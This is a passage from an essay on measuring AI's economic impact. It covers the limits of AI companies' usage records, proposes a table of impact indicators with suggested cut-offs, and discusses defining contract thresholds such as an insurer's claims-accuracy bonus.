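The records are more informative about how people work. In the index's June report, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session producing one had a single human prompt. Exposure scores and job titles would not show this difference in how much people delegate.

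But the records don't show whether anyone used the blog post, how long the user spent checking it or what they would have done without Claude. They also cover only one company's products, so a lawyer who uses a specialised legal service looks like someone who doesn't use AI. Anthropic has surveyed about 9,700 users to fill some of the gaps. Respondents said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests, but about 30% of them had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

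OpenAI's records have similar limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025. The legal staff could have got far more done, or they could just have had far more text to read. The share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence that people are willing to delegate long tasks, but it does not show whether the agents completed them.

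AI companies could make these records much more useful by asking a random sample of users, a week later, whether they used the result unchanged, edited it or threw it away.

### A short list of indicators

The cut-offs in this table are suggestions, and others could be reasonable. The table leaves out exposure scores, lines of code and the amount of text agents generate, because all of these can rise without an increase in work that people would accept.

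| Indicator | Modest impact | Large impact | Transformative impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on typical office tasks, after checking, rework and missed errors | Under 15% | 15–60% | Over 60% |
| Accepted output per hour at firms that adopt AI, relative to similar firms that haven't yet | Up to 15% higher | 15–100% higher | More than doubled |
| Human checking of routine AI work, with errors no more common than in staff's work | Nearly every item | A sample | Rare exceptions |
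| Jobs at adopting firms that disappear or change their main duties within three years | Under 10% | 10–40% | Over 40% |
| TFP growth above its earlier trend, averaged over five years | Under 0.3 points a year | 0.3–1.5 points | Over 1.5 points |
| National economic growth, sustained for five years | Near its normal rate | About double | Faster than any country has sustained before |

The first four rows are judgement calls. The TFP row is easier to base on published estimates, because Acemoglu's forecast works out at about 0.07 percentage points a year, and Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios at about 0.5 and 2.3. The last row follows Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive version of Korinek and colleagues' model. In that version, unemployment stays within the historical range even when growth roughly doubles. Knowledge workers' wages and job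 prospects worsen only in the scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history.

A national figure can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, so it should count as evidence of AI's impact only if firms that adopted AI show a larger change than firms that didn't. It also helps to compare the rows. If tasks get much cheaper but accepted output per hour hardly rises, the firm probably has a bottleneck, such as review. If adopting firms pull far ahead of other firms while national productivity stays flat, too few firms may have adopted AI, or the affected work may be a small part of the economy.

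Anyone using the table should set the cut-offs before collecting the data. Otherwise enthusiasts and sceptics can change the cut-offs as easily as they have changed the criteria for AGI.

### Where a threshold is still necessary

Contracts, laws and forecasts often depend on a yes-or-no condition, so someone has to define what meets it. The definition doesn't have to mention AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, replaced their AGI condition with fixed dates.

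An insurer, for example, could agree to pay its AI supplier a bonus if the system settles at least 90% of a random sample of 200 claims correctly, as judged by a named auditor who doesn't know which decisions came from AI. But if the system gets 91% right, its true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 95% because of sampling error. The contract should therefore specify whether 91% in the sample is enough, or whether the whole range has to be above 90%.
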